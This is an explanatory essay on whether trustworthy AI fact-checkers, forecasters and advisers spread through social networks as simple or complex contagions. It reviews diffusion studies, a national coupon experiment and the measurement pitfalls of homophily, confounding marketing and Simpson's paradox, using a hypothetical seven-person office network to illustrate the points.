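# Whether trustworthy AI advisory tools spread like simple or complex contagions

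## What simple and complex contagion mean for an AI adviser

An AI advisory tool is an AI system that people consult for a judgement, such as whether a claim is true, how likely an event is, or which option to choose. People often adopt new tools through other people, and researchers who study how products and habits spread through social networks distinguish two patterns. In a simple contagion, each contact with a user has an independent chance of causing adoption, so one contact can be enough. In a complex contagion, contact with several users raises the chance of adoption beyond what independent contacts would give, and many people don't adopt until a second or third acquaintance has. Few researchers have tested which pattern AI advisory tools follow, so much of the evidence comes from other products.

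Suppose Ben, an office worker, sees his colleague Ana run a doubtful statistic through an AI fact-checker before she puts it on a slide. He might try the tool that afternoon, or he might forget about it until Chloe does the same thing a week later and Dev mentions it at lunch. If he tries it only then, the reason matters. Chloe and Dev may just have reminded him, and either of them could have prompted him without Ana. Or Ben may have reasoned that three people whose judgement he knows would not all bother with a useless tool, which he could not have concluded from watching Ana use it three times.

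### What people are adopting

People can use an ordinary chatbot for fact-checking. In the Reuters Institute's international survey *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news each week, and a third of those users ask it to judge how reliable a news source is. On the social network X, people publicly ask such questions of Grok, the platform's own chatbot. The research group Forethought explains in *Design Sketches* (2025) that bots also write some of X's community notes, which are short corrections that appear with a post once readers from across the political spectrum find them helpful.

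The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried a current forecasting tool from the company FutureSearch. Such a tool is usually a leading model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Using it feels like using any other chatbot, but slower and more expensive. The best of these systems are now about as good as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals did better by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

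Advice on decisions is the broadest of these uses and the hardest to distinguish from ordinary chat. Americans increasingly ask AI bots about their own health, according to polls in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that people often use language models for personal and highly specialised advice. People's choices therefore depend on whether the models are reliable and well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A tool is trustworthy in this sense if it is accurate, honest about uncertainty and dependable enough to justify people's reliance on it, none of which is established by its popularity.

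"Adoption" covers several stages. A person hears of a tool, tries it, keeps using it or drops it, and may eventually start to act on its answers without checking them. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 61% of people had tried a standalone generative AI system, but only 34% used one in a given week. Frequent use can also grow at a different rate from overall use. The share of US adults who use chatbots at all rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew polling cited in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The share who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% between March and August 2026, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

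Reliance is harder to measure, but one rough sign is whether people check an answer's sources. Across 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through to the original source, so roughly half of these users click through only sometimes or not at all.

Social influence may matter at one stage of a tool's uptake and hardly at all at another. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) describes a study of Skype, the internet calling service, from 2003 to 2011. A person's chance of signing up rose in proportion to the share of their contacts who already had, but people quit individually, with no visible chain of departures. The effect on sign-ups may not be as strong for a fact-checker, because it is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it, whereas Skype is worthless without friends to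 call. Even so, the difference between joining and quitting is a good reason to study each stage of an AI tool's uptake separately.

News of a tool can spread differently from its use. Centola and Macy (2007) set out the distinction between simple and complex contagion in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. Their example of a simple contagion is the score of a football match, which people need to hear only once. They add that knowing about an innovation is rarely enough to make someone adopt it. News of a fact-checker could therefore spread through a company in a day while its use spread slowly from one desk to the next.

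### A network of seven people

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev share an office and all know one another. Elif, Farid and Grace work at another firm and also know one another. The only link between the two firms is Ana's friendship with Elif, whom she knows from university. Each office has high clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. Ana and Elif's friendship is a long tie, a connection between people who share few or no other contacts. Suppose the maker of a fact-checker chooses Ana as the seed, the person who gets the tool first in the hope that others will follow.

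If the tool spreads as a simple contagion, Ana alone can introduce it to both firms. Ben, Chloe, Dev and Elif each have some chance of picking it up from her, and if Elif does, Farid and Grace may get it from Elif. The long tie between Ana and Elif is then the most valuable link, because it is the only one between the two firms.

Now give everyone a threshold of two, so that each person adopts once two of their contacts have. If only Ana has the tool, nobody else adopts it. If Ben gets it as well, Chloe and Dev each see two users and adopt, and the whole office has it. It spreads no further, because Elif still knows only one user. Even if Ben made friends with Elif and she adopted, Farid and Grace would each see only one user, so they wouldn't adopt. No number of users in Ana's office would therefore be enough to spread the tool through the second firm. Within Ana's office, two users were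 the critical mass, the level above which use went on growing without further promotion.

A threshold can be a number of contacts or a share of them. Centola's handbook chapter *Complex contagions* points out that when a behaviour needs wide acceptance, non-adopters also have an influence, because their abstaining suggests that the behaviour isn't widely accepted. Two users look like a norm among three colleagues but an eccentricity among forty. This also assumes that Ben can see or hear about the use, whereas somebody who quietly consults a chatbot about a contract or a rash exposes nobody to it.

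*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses a looser definition of complex contagion that suits advisory tools better, because real people don't automatically adopt a tool once they know exactly two users. In its model, each contact with a user brings a basic chance of adoption. The contagion is complex if that chance changes once a person has met a certain number of different users, and simple if it stays the same. A rise in the chance is called positive social reinforcement. Suppose the basic chance is 20%, the reinforced chance is 80% and the threshold is two users. Ana's example gives Ben a 20% chance of adopting. If he doesn't, Chloe's example gives him an 80% chance, compared with another 20% in a simple contagion. Ben could therefore adopt after Ana alone or still refuse after both.

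More exposure makes adoption more likely even in a simple contagion, just as two coin tosses are more likely than one to produce a head. So if people with three adopting friends adopt more often than people with one, that doesn't show whether the contagion is simple or complex. Repetition by one person is also different from agreement among several. If Ana shows Ben her fact-checker every day for a month, she is still only one source.

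In this literature, "contagion" is a model of how something passes between people, and it implies nothing bad about the thing that passes. Guilbeault and colleagues note that researchers once applied the same theory to HIV and to the measures that prevent it. The theory explained the rapid spread of the virus well, but not why the preventive measures failed to spread through the same networks. Guilbeault and colleagues' explanation is that one source can be enough to pass on an infection, while a burdensome or unfamiliar precaution usually needs several. Likewise, an excellent AI fact-checker could spread in the same pattern as a terrible one, or more slowly.

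### What depends on the answer

Suppose the maker of the fact-checker can train only forty people. If use spreads as a simple contagion, it should pick them from forty different workplaces, because two trainees in one office would mostly expose the same colleagues and the second would add little. If use spreads as a complex contagion, forty scattered trainees may achieve very little, since each would be the only user in their workplace. Four groups of ten who work together might do far better, because their colleagues would see several people using the tool from the start.

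If an AI adviser benefits from social reinforcement, that is a reason to consider concentrating on connected groups, but it is far from proof that doing so is the better plan. Wan and colleagues describe a trade-off between reinforcement, which comes from links inside a close group, and reach, which comes from links scattered across a population. Which arrangement works better depends on how strong the reinforcement is. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), a little randomness in people's choices is enough for long ties to speed up even the spread of behaviour with thresholds.

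### Trust and adoption

Forethought has thought more than most about how tools of this kind might catch on. Its *Design Sketches* set out five for what it calls collective epistemics, meaning the ways a society works out what is true:

- community notes that cover the whole internet;
- software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences;
- track records for public figures and organisations;
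- tests of whether AI systems are honest and free of bias and flattery;
- a way to trace any claim back to its evidence.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is a wider set of sketches that adds forecasts as easy to get as a web search and "angels-on-the-shoulder" that help people as they make decisions.

Technology is not the main obstacle to most of these. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note on a post would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It is unsure whether people would adopt the notes, and whether they would trust good versions and distrust distorted ones. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) had already warned that people could trust AI's findings too little as well as too much.

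The argument most relevant to contagion is in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. Adoption depends partly on trust, and wide use in turn makes a tool more trusted. This loop would work just as well for a mediocre tool that arrived early, or for one built to push an agenda. Users might then stay with it even when better tools existed, particularly if it kept recommending itself. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in". It still favours getting early versions into use where adoption is the bottleneck, arguing that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and it wants tools open to audit so people can check which ones deserve trust.

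The loop, in which trust grows with adoption, supports complex contagion only if "adoption" means use among Ben's friends. That would be social reinforcement, and a third user could then count for more than the first. But "adoption" could also mean that a product has hundreds of millions of users and Ben has read about it in the newspaper. People could trust a famous brand because of its size, and it could still spread through single contacts, or through none.

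Survey evidence is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may have built that trust, or people who already trusted them may have been more likely to start using them.

The loop is also probably stronger for some tools than for others. A forecasting tool can build a public record of hits and misses, which Forethought expects to help adoption a good deal. Such a record could convince a careful reader who knows no other users. Forethought sees lock-in as the central concern for tools that rule on misinformation. People have less evidence for judging those tools, so the opinions of others may count for more.

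### Tools that arrive without a recommendation

AI advisers may not spread by either kind of contagion, because both assume that people get their tools from one another. A platform can show an AI answer to all its users, and an employer can build an assistant into programs its staff already use. People's contacts would then have little effect on adoption. For example, people see Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with search results, without anyone recommending them. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read these summaries, more than use chatbots.

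Forethought leans toward this approach for many of its own sketches. It thinks most people will not care enough to look for better ways to judge what they read. One way around this is to build the tools into social networks and browsers. Another is to serve the experts and systems that everyone else depends on, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data.

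This kind of delivery probably weakens the link between use and trust. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are much more closely linked for AI chatbots than for social media. It attributes this to people choosing to ask a chatbot for news, while on social media they run into news whether they trust it or not. An AI summary at the top of a search page is more like the social media feed, so a large readership would be poor evidence of how much readers believe it.

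Giving people a tool does not guarantee that they will use it, however. By 2013 Google had given everyone who used one of its services an account on Google+, its social network. Hardly anybody used it, though everybody had heard of it, and Centola argues that people saw this and decided something must be wrong with the product. Google closed it in 2019. The parallel with an AI adviser is loose because, as Centola says, a social network is only useful if one's friends are on it, while a search engine is useful without them. A fact-checker is more like a search engine. Still, if a whole department has an assistant and visibly ignores it, people could decide that something is wrong with it too.

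Institutions and personal contacts can also combine to spread a tool. Mass media increased Twitter adoption, but Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which peer influence accounted for most of the adoption. With an AI adviser, an employer might get people to try it, and colleagues might determine whether they rely on its answers.

If people adopt an AI adviser mainly because a platform or employer switches it on, use should jump at that point, and by as much among people with no adopting friends as among people with many. If people adopt it mainly through their contacts, uptake should follow who knows whom, and it is then worth testing whether a second or third adopting contact adds more than the first did.

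## How a second or third contact changes the chance of adoption

Suppose each colleague who uses an AI fact-checker gives Ben a 10% chance of adopting it, whatever his other colleagues do. With one such colleague, he has a 90% chance of not adopting. With two he would have to resist both, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so his chance of adopting is 19%. Three colleagues make it 27% and five make it 41%. In general, if each contact has a chance p of causing adoption and c contacts act independently, the chance that a person adopts is

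1 − (1 − p)^c.

In a simple contagion, each adopting colleague has an independent chance of leading a person to take up the tool. If that chance is 10%, we would expect 19% of people with two adopting colleagues to take it up. Only a higher rate, such as 35%, is evidence of social reinforcement.

Reinforcement is present when two contacts persuade more people than two independent contacts would. The second contact can still add less than the first, although people sometimes expect it to add more. When p, the chance of adoption after one contact, is small, two independent contacts almost exactly double it, for example from 1% to 1.99%. When p is large, they fall well short of doubling it because many people have already adopted after the first. If one contact persuades 50% of people, two independent contacts should persuade 75%. If two in fact persuade 90%, there is reinforcement, even though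 the second contact added 40 points and the first added 50.

The excess can also be negative. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rumour, which may be less satisfying to pass on once many people know it. An AI fact-checker could similarly lose its appeal for someone who likes being the only one in the office with a new gadget.

Many claims of complex contagion have not met this standard. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, compared earlier studies that reported adoption rates by number of adopting contacts. Only one, on link sharing on a social network, showed a second adopter multiplying the chance of adoption, although several others had claimed evidence of complex contagion. Even that study did not randomly vary how many adopters people were exposed to.

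### Why adoption records mislead

Most evidence on adoption comes from records of who knows whom and when each person adopted. A researcher can count how many of a person's contacts had adopted at each point and compare the adoption rates with the benchmark. This comparison can mislead because people with two adopting contacts also differ in other ways from people with one.

One reason is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Ana, Ben and Chloe may be friends because they all work with statistics, and people who work with statistics have more use for a fact-checker, so all three could adopt it without influencing one another. The more of Ben's friends adopt it, the more likely he is to be the kind of person who would use it. His chance of adopting would therefore appear to rise with the number of adopting friends even if he never noticed what they were using.

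Friends can also respond to the same outside cause. The best-known dispute about this concerns tetracycline, a new antibiotic in the 1950s. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel used pharmacy records to find when about 125 doctors in four Midwestern cities first prescribed it, and asked the doctors which colleagues they went to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. Doctors named by many colleagues took up the drug earlier, and its use among them accelerated, while isolated doctors adopted it at a steadier rate. *The Diffusion of an Innovation Among Physicians* (1957) became a classic demonstration of social contagion.

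Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalyzed the data in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), adding information on how heavily drug companies had advertised tetracycline. Once they controlled for marketing, the contagion effect disappeared. The number of colleagues who prescribed the drug had grown over the same months in which the advertising built up, so an analysis that included only colleagues attributed the effect of the advertising to them as well. Van den Bulte and Lilien also saw little reason for doctors to wait for one another, since tetracycline resembled antibiotics they already knew. The data cover too few doctors to prove that colleagues had no influence, but with marketing controlled for, they no longer provide evidence that colleagues did.

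An AI tool's maker also tends to promote it hardest when people are first starting to use it. If a firm announces an assistant in March, trains staff in April and sends reminders in May, both the number of colleagues using it and everyone's reasons to try it will increase throughout the spring.

The common cause may be unplanned. Riedl, Bjelland and colleagues (2018), in *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour*, describe two large experiments with a mobile phone operator. In the main one, the operator texted a different voucher code for free mobile data to each of 70,000 randomly chosen customers. Anyone could use a code and pass it on. Within two weeks, 886,025 people had redeemed one, and almost 80% of them had used the same code. Riedl and colleagues found that people had posted codes on internet forums, where anyone searching for free data could find them. They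 estimate that 89% of the most popular code's users got it by searching and 11% from somebody they knew.

About 37% of people who redeemed a voucher had no earlier adopter among their phone contacts. When a code passed between contacts, it typically travelled about 700 metres, whereas users of the most popular codes were scattered across the country. Without data on individual codes and locations, two friends who found the same forum page on different days would have looked as if one had influenced the other. The same mistake could occur when a popular post recommends a chatbot to thousands of people who know one another.

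On social media, researchers must also work out what people actually saw. *The simple rules of social contagion* compares how users of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg responded to repeated exposure. A message's position on the screen strongly affected whether people passed it on, and the response to repeated exposure became much simpler once the analysis accounted for visibility. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) lists exposure through the platform and homophily as sources of error in such studies. If Ben clicks on a friend's post about a fact-checker and the feed then shows him two more, his interest caused the extra exposures, not the other way round.

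### Contacts present and contacts needed

Even when contacts do persuade someone, the records can overstate how many it took. Ben might decide on Monday to try a fact-checker after watching Ana use it. He has nothing to check until Friday, and by then Chloe and Dev are using it too. The record shows three adopting contacts when he first uses it, although Ana alone persuaded him.

Ignoring the length of exposure causes a similar error. Suppose each week spent beside a user gives Ben an independent 10% chance of adopting. If Ana has used the tool for three weeks and Chloe for one, Ben has had four chances, which give him a 34% chance of adopting overall. A researcher who counts contacts instead of weeks would expect 19% from two contacts and would mistake the difference for reinforcement. People with several adopting contacts have often been exposed for longer, because the first of those contacts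 started some time ago.

Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, tested how much dates and contacts can reveal about why people adopt. They used simulated people whose reasons for adopting were known. Some adopted through independent contacts, some once the share of adopters among their contacts passed a threshold, and some spontaneously. The researchers then tried to infer each person's reason from the history of that person and their immediate contacts.

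They were right about 90% of the time in the easiest version, where they had to distinguish only simple from complex adoption and knew how persuasive contacts were and how high thresholds were. With all three kinds of adoption and none of those values known, their accuracy fell to 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Timing was the most useful clue. A person with a threshold adopts just after the contact who takes them past it, while a person who responds to single contacts is unlikely to wait long after the first contact adopts. They had most difficulty when one adopter was enough, either because each contact was very persuasive or because the threshold was very low, though confusing those two cases would do little harm to someone promoting a tool.

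Real adoptions were much harder to classify. Andres and colleagues applied two methods to 6,274 cases of Twitter users taking up hashtags of the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement. One method classified 79% of these adoptions as spontaneous. The other classified 71% as simple and only 6% as spontaneous. Both methods assumed that people act as soon as they are persuaded, but Twitter users often wait before they post. Andres and colleagues therefore built a simulation with such delays and trained one of the methods on it. This version classified 72% of simulated cases correctly, and it labeled most of the real adoptions as simple. That result can't be checked because nobody knows the true reasons for the real adoptions, and using a hashtag takes much less commitment than relying on an AI adviser. But if the answer can change this much with the method, a single analysis of a chatbot's usage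 logs is not convincing evidence of how its use spread.

The order in which people adopt may also help distinguish simple from complex contagion. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) presents a method that compares this order with people's positions in the network. In a simple contagion, people with many contacts tend to adopt early because any one contact can pass the behaviour on. If people instead wait until a certain share of their contacts have adopted, those with many contacts tend to adopt later because they need more adopters to reach that share.

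### When different groups go into one average

A more basic problem arises if some groups are more willing to adopt than others. In a hypothetical large firm, colleagues always influence one another independently. Each colleague who uses an AI fact-checker gives a person a 10% chance of adopting it in the accounts division and a 40% chance in the research division. By the benchmark, a person with two such colleagues should have a 19% chance of adopting it in accounts and a 64% chance in research.

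The tool spreads faster in research, so people there more often have two colleagues who use it. Suppose the firm looks at 1,000 people who have one colleague using it, 900 of them in accounts, and 1,000 people who have two, 500 of them in research.

| | Adopt with one adopting colleague | Adopt with two adopting colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 90 of 900 (10%) | 95 of 500 (19%) |
| Research | 40 of 100 (40%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
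| Whole firm | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 415 of 1,000 (41.5%) |
| Benchmark for the whole firm | 13% | 24.3% |

Both divisions match the benchmark exactly, but the firm as a whole exceeds it by 17 points only because the columns contain different mixes of people. An analyst who didn't know about the divisions would wrongly conclude that a second colleague has a powerful reinforcing effect.

Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, show mathematically how general this problem is. Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each of the pooled groups. They consider many groups in which each additional adopter raises the rate of adoption by the same amount, as in a simple contagion. That amount differs between groups, perhaps because their norms differ. Groups where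 it is large accumulate many adopters more often, so they make up most of the groups with many adopters, while groups where it is small make up most of those with few. If a researcher averages over all groups with the same number of adopters, each adopter therefore seems to become more influential as the number grows.

In one example, each group has 20 members, and the strongest transmission rate is a thousand times the weakest, with weak rates far more common. Most groups with fewer than five adopters are slow-spreading, and those with more adopters are mostly the fastest-spreading. The average across groups therefore shows almost no effect from the first few adopters and then a sudden jump, as it would if people adopted only after reaching a threshold, though nobody in the model has one.

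In a second example, closer to the adoption of a tool, an innovation has the same benefit in every group, but groups differ in how much each additional adopter counts. Within every group, each new adopter counts for less than the one before, which is the opposite of reinforcement. The pooled data still show a threshold at around nine adopters out of 20. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues conclude that averaging over different groups systematically biases researchers towards finding complex contagion.

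Differences between people cause this error only if they are correlated with exposure. In the invented firm, if 900 of the 1,000 people in each column had worked in accounts, 23.5% of those with two adopting colleagues would have adopted, slightly less than the benchmark of 24.3%. Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) examined this condition in *Emergent contagion complexity*, using simulations of 256 people with about 18 contacts each, in two communities with few links between them. Each adopting contact had a 1% chance of persuading someone in one community and a 4% chance in the other. When Tang and colleagues fitted a single rule to everyone, they got the S-shaped curve usually associated with complex contagion. When they assigned the two rates to people regardless of community, or mixed the communities more thoroughly, the curve stayed close to that of a simple contagion.

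AI tools seem likely to meet the condition, because programmers mostly work with programmers and lawyers with lawyers, and the professions differ in how useful they find a given tool and how much their employers let them use it.

Tang and colleagues also propose a way to detect the error. They fit one model in which everyone follows the same rule and others in which different people follow different rules, then test how well each predicts the behaviour of people left out of the fitting. They choose the smallest number of rules that predicts about as well as the best model. In their simulations, this method chose one rule when everyone responded to reinforcement and two when the data came from two simple contagions. So far they have tried it only on two clearly separated communities. No one has yet shown that a real contagion that looked complex was a mixture of simple ones, so the error is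 only a possible explanation of earlier findings.

### The coupon experiment

All these problems arise because people's circumstances and choices determine how many adopters they meet. If a lottery determines the number instead, people who meet one adopter and people who meet two should be alike on average. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment across a whole country. They randomly exposed people to one or two friends whom a marketing campaign had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. They used three months of call and text records to identify who knew whom in a network of 48 million people. The main analysis covers about 2.5 million observations.

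Not everyone the campaign encouraged used the coupon, so there are two ways to measure the effect. An intent-to-treat estimate compares people by how many encouraged friends they had, whether or not those friends did anything. It relies only on the lottery, but it dilutes the influence of friends who used the coupon by also counting friends who ignored it. On average, people in the data had 0.71 encouraged friends but only 0.08 "activated" friends, meaning encouraged friends who had redeemed the coupon before the person did.

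An instrumental-variable estimate measures the effect of activated friends using only the differences in friends' behaviour that the lottery produced. It then scales up the result to allow for the friends who did nothing. Simply comparing people who have activated friends with people who don't would be misleading, because the friends of keen users may be keen themselves.

The table gives the effects after seven days, in percentage points. Without such influence, about 0.1% of people redeemed the coupon. The intent-to-treat figures come from a check that excluded the 6% of observations for which the statistical model predicted probabilities outside the range 0 to 1.

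| | One friend | Two friends | Two friends if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged friends (intent-to-treat) | 0.07 | 0.40 | about 0.14 |
| Activated friends (instrumental variable) | 1.0 | 6.0 | about 2.0 |

By either measure, two friends had about three times the effect expected if friends acted independently. The intent-to-treat result is more convincing because a mixture of keen and reluctant groups could not produce it. The lottery gives each group the same chance of having two encouraged friends, and under independence, two encouraged friends could at most double the effect of one in any group.

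Lee and colleagues express the excess as a number, α, in their formula for the chance of adoption. An α of 1 means contacts act independently. Above 1, they reinforce one another, and below 1, they weaken one another. The researchers find α by taking the effect of one friend and searching for the value that yields the observed effect of two. When adoption is as rare as it was here, α is close to the observed effect of two friends divided by the effect expected if the friends acted independently. Their estimate of α was 3.1 after seven days and between 2.3 and 2.6 in the first two days.

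The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 6.0-point estimate has a standard error of 1.2, which gives a range of roughly 3.6 to 8.4. An ordinary regression that did not use the lottery put adoption with two activated friends at 3.8 times the level with one, compared with just over six times in the instrumental-variable analysis. This difference is surprising because homophily would normally inflate the ordinary estimate, and Lee and colleagues could not identify the reason for it. *Complex Contagion in Viral Marketing* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported a fourfold increase from the second friend. All three ratios are well above two, which is the most they could be if each friend's influence were independent.

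Lee and colleagues also used a third method, which repeatedly reshuffles the encouragement among the original customers to see how often chance alone would produce results like the real ones. They used one of these tests to check whether a second encouraged friend has any effect once a person already has one. Such an effect would fit simple contagion just as well, because under simple contagion a second friend also independently adds to the chance of adoption. The evidence for reinforcement therefore comes mainly from the comparison with the benchmark.

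### Shared friends

Friends had more influence if they shared other friends with the person. Lee and colleagues call this overlap embeddedness, and measure it as the number of friends two people have in common relative to their total number of friends. In the intent-to-treat results, one encouraged friend had no detectable effect on redemption if the two people shared no friends, but raised it by about 0.07 points at average embeddedness.

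Lee and colleagues think the better explanation for the result is that people with many friends in common have stronger relationships. The shared friends could also have passed the coupon along, with Ana giving it to Chloe, who gives it to Ben. The researchers consider this too rare to explain the result, because both steps would have to succeed and people had, on average, fewer than three friends in common with the original customer. Hardly anyone redeemed a coupon in the first six hours without direct influence, which also suggests that few coupons arrived indirectly.

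They also conclude that embeddedness affects how well reinforcement works, but the intent-to-treat figures are less clear on this. An average amount of overlap added about 0.07 points to the effect of one encouraged friend and 0.10 to the effect of two. The second figure is less than double the first, and it is imprecise. Shared friends clearly make one friend more persuasive, but they may not make a second friend add more than the first.

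This would mean that Ana is more likely to persuade Ben, who knows everyone she works with, to use an AI adviser than she is to persuade Elif, whom she knows from university. It would also complicate counting contacts, because two distant acquaintances might matter less than one close colleague.

### How far the experiment carries over

The instrumental-variable estimates depend on the assumption that encouraging a friend affects a person only if that friend redeems the coupon. Lee and colleagues find this plausible because the encouragement was slight, but they accept that it might have changed what friends talked about. A friend might also forward a coupon without using it, in which case the method would attribute the effect to friends who redeemed theirs, and the estimates would be too high. The intent-to-treat estimates do not depend on this assumption.

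As in the voucher experiments of Riedl and colleagues, some customers posted their codes online. Lee and colleagues found four codes with 10 to 50 times the usual number of activations and removed the cases connected with them, about 5% of the sample. They also had to assume that influence from elsewhere in the network was small. The full data belong to a company, so outsiders can check only part of the work, using a public version that covers 70,000 people.

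Few people had two activated friends. Only 2.2% of the people exposed had ties to both customers in a pair, and if each of two friends has a 10% chance of redeeming a coupon, both will do so only 1% of the time. Lee and colleagues excluded people connected to more than two of the original customers, so the experiment can't show what a third friend adds. A third might add as much reinforcement as the second, or friends beyond the second might add nothing.

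The experiment also did not compare two friends with one friend who mentions the coupon twice, so the second friend may have served only as a reminder. This distinction matters for an AI adviser because its maker can send unlimited reminders but can't supply recommendations from independent colleagues.

Finally, a coupon is a much simpler product than an adviser. People redeem it once, get their data and can see that it worked. Somebody who starts using an AI fact-checker has to decide each day whether to believe it, and may not find out for months that it was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that friends can reinforce one another when people try something new, but it provides no evidence about whether they keep using it or how much they rely on it. Its α of 3 also can't be used to estimate the figure for a chatbot.

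### What growth curves can't show

The maker of an AI tool usually knows how many people use it each week but not who influenced whom. The growth curve may seem to show whether contacts reinforce one another. In a simple contagion, use at first grows by about the same percentage in each period. With reinforcement, that percentage might be expected to rise as more people come to have several contacts who use the tool.

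Lee and colleagues simulated adoption on a random network in which everyone had 20 contacts. At the start, each adopter led to about 1.2 further adoptions. When α was 1, meaning no reinforcement between individuals, use grew exponentially. Growth looked much the same with reinforcement at α = 1.2, and became faster than exponential only when they raised α to 2.

Reinforcement from a second or third contact has few opportunities to affect adoption. While a tool is rare, hardly anyone has two contacts who use it, so nearly all adoptions come from single contacts. If the tool is so contagious that it soon becomes common, moderate reinforcement makes little difference, because most people would have adopted it anyway. An exponential adoption curve is therefore compatible with both simple and complex contagion.

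The coupon's α of about 3 is higher than any of the values in these simulations, so strong reinforcement could sometimes visibly change the shape of a growth curve. But an upward bend would not prove reinforcement, because a marketing campaign, a better version of the tool or a keener group of new users could also cause it. Use of the most popular voucher code in the 2018 experiments grew in a straight line, by nearly 49,000 users a day, because strangers kept finding it online.

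A company that wants to know how its AI fact-checker spreads would have to record how many of each person's colleagues already use it, even for people who never adopt it. It could learn more by inviting users at random, so that some people have one invited colleague and others have two, and comparing what share of each group adopts it.

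## Why people may wait for several others before relying on an AI adviser

Ben has watched Ana use her AI fact-checker and could try it himself in a minute. If he waits until Chloe and Dev use it too, their use must affect his decision in some way. Centola and Macy suggest four possible reasons. An innovation may be more valuable when other people have it (complementarity). Having several users may make it more believable (credibility) or more acceptable (legitimacy), and enthusiasm may spread from person to person (emotional contagion). Centola and Macy's examples were strikes, fashions, urban legends and unproven technologies, so applying these reasons to AI advisers is mostly inference.

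### The four reasons applied to AI advice

Whether an AI adviser becomes more useful as others adopt it depends on what people want it for. If Ben only wants to know whether a claim is true, a fact-checker is useful to him even if nobody else trusts it. If he wants to settle an argument with Chloe, she has to accept the tool's verdict, so it becomes more useful as more people around him trust it. A forecaster can become less useful as it spreads, because an investor can profit from a good forecast only until rivals have the same one. The value of most advice on decisions doesn't depend on who else uses it, but a job applicant who does without it may lose out to applicants who use it.

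Waiting can also make a tool easier to adopt. Centola and Macy note that many innovations burden early adopters more than those who come later. By the time Dev tries the fact-checker, Ana may have found out which kinds of claim it gets wrong. But Dev may decide that he doesn't need the tool, because he can ask Ana to check things for him. In that case, a second user nearby would make him less likely to adopt it.

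Credibility is probably the most important reason people wait for several others before relying on an AI adviser, since people who need advice are often poorly placed to judge it. Suppose Ben thinks an AI fact-checker is as likely to be good as bad, and that any given colleague has a 60% chance of adopting a good one and a 30% chance of adopting a bad one. If his colleague Ana uses it, the odds that it is good double from 1:1 to 2:1, which makes him 67% sure. If Chloe uses it too, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80%. If Ben wants to be 75% sure before he relies on the tool, his threshold is therefore two users, but if 60% is enough for him to try it, his threshold is one.

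Colleagues who decline the tool lower Ben's confidence in it. If Ana uses it but Dev has looked at it and declined, Ben is only 53% sure. His initial confidence also matters. In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, participants all read the same advice, written by ChatGPT, but rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic if they believed ChatGPT had written it than if they believed another online worker had. If such a bias made Ben start at odds of 1:2, he would need three users instead of two.

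This calculation assumes that Ben's colleagues reached their opinions independently. If Chloe adopted the tool only because Ana had, he learns little from her use. It also assumes that they can tell a good tool from a bad one. If they would adopt a good one 55% of the time and a bad one 50%, each user raises the odds that the tool is good by only a tenth, and Ben needs twelve users to be 75% sure. So when advice is hard to check, people need other users' opinions more, even though those opinions are less informative.

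AI fact-checkers, forecasters and advisers differ a good deal in how easily users can judge them. A user can follow a fact-checker's links and see whether the sources support its answer. One forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, but the user can look up its public record. Somebody who takes a job on an AI adviser's recommendation never learns how the other job would have turned out, and so has good reason to consider what other users think.

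Legitimacy concerns what others will think of the user. Checking a colleague's figures with an AI tool might look like distrust, and some chatbots have a political reputation. A manager who relies on a forecast from a tool that nobody else uses may take all the blame if it is wrong. Centola's handbook chapter distinguishes legitimacy from credibility, for which a certain number of users may be enough. Legitimacy usually requires a large share of a person's contacts to use the tool.

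Emotional contagion seems the least relevant. It is strongest in crowds, and people usually consult an AI fact-checker alone. Excitement at a launch event might persuade staff to sign up, but it is unlikely to keep them using the tool to check statistics months later.

### Measuring how many others people wait for

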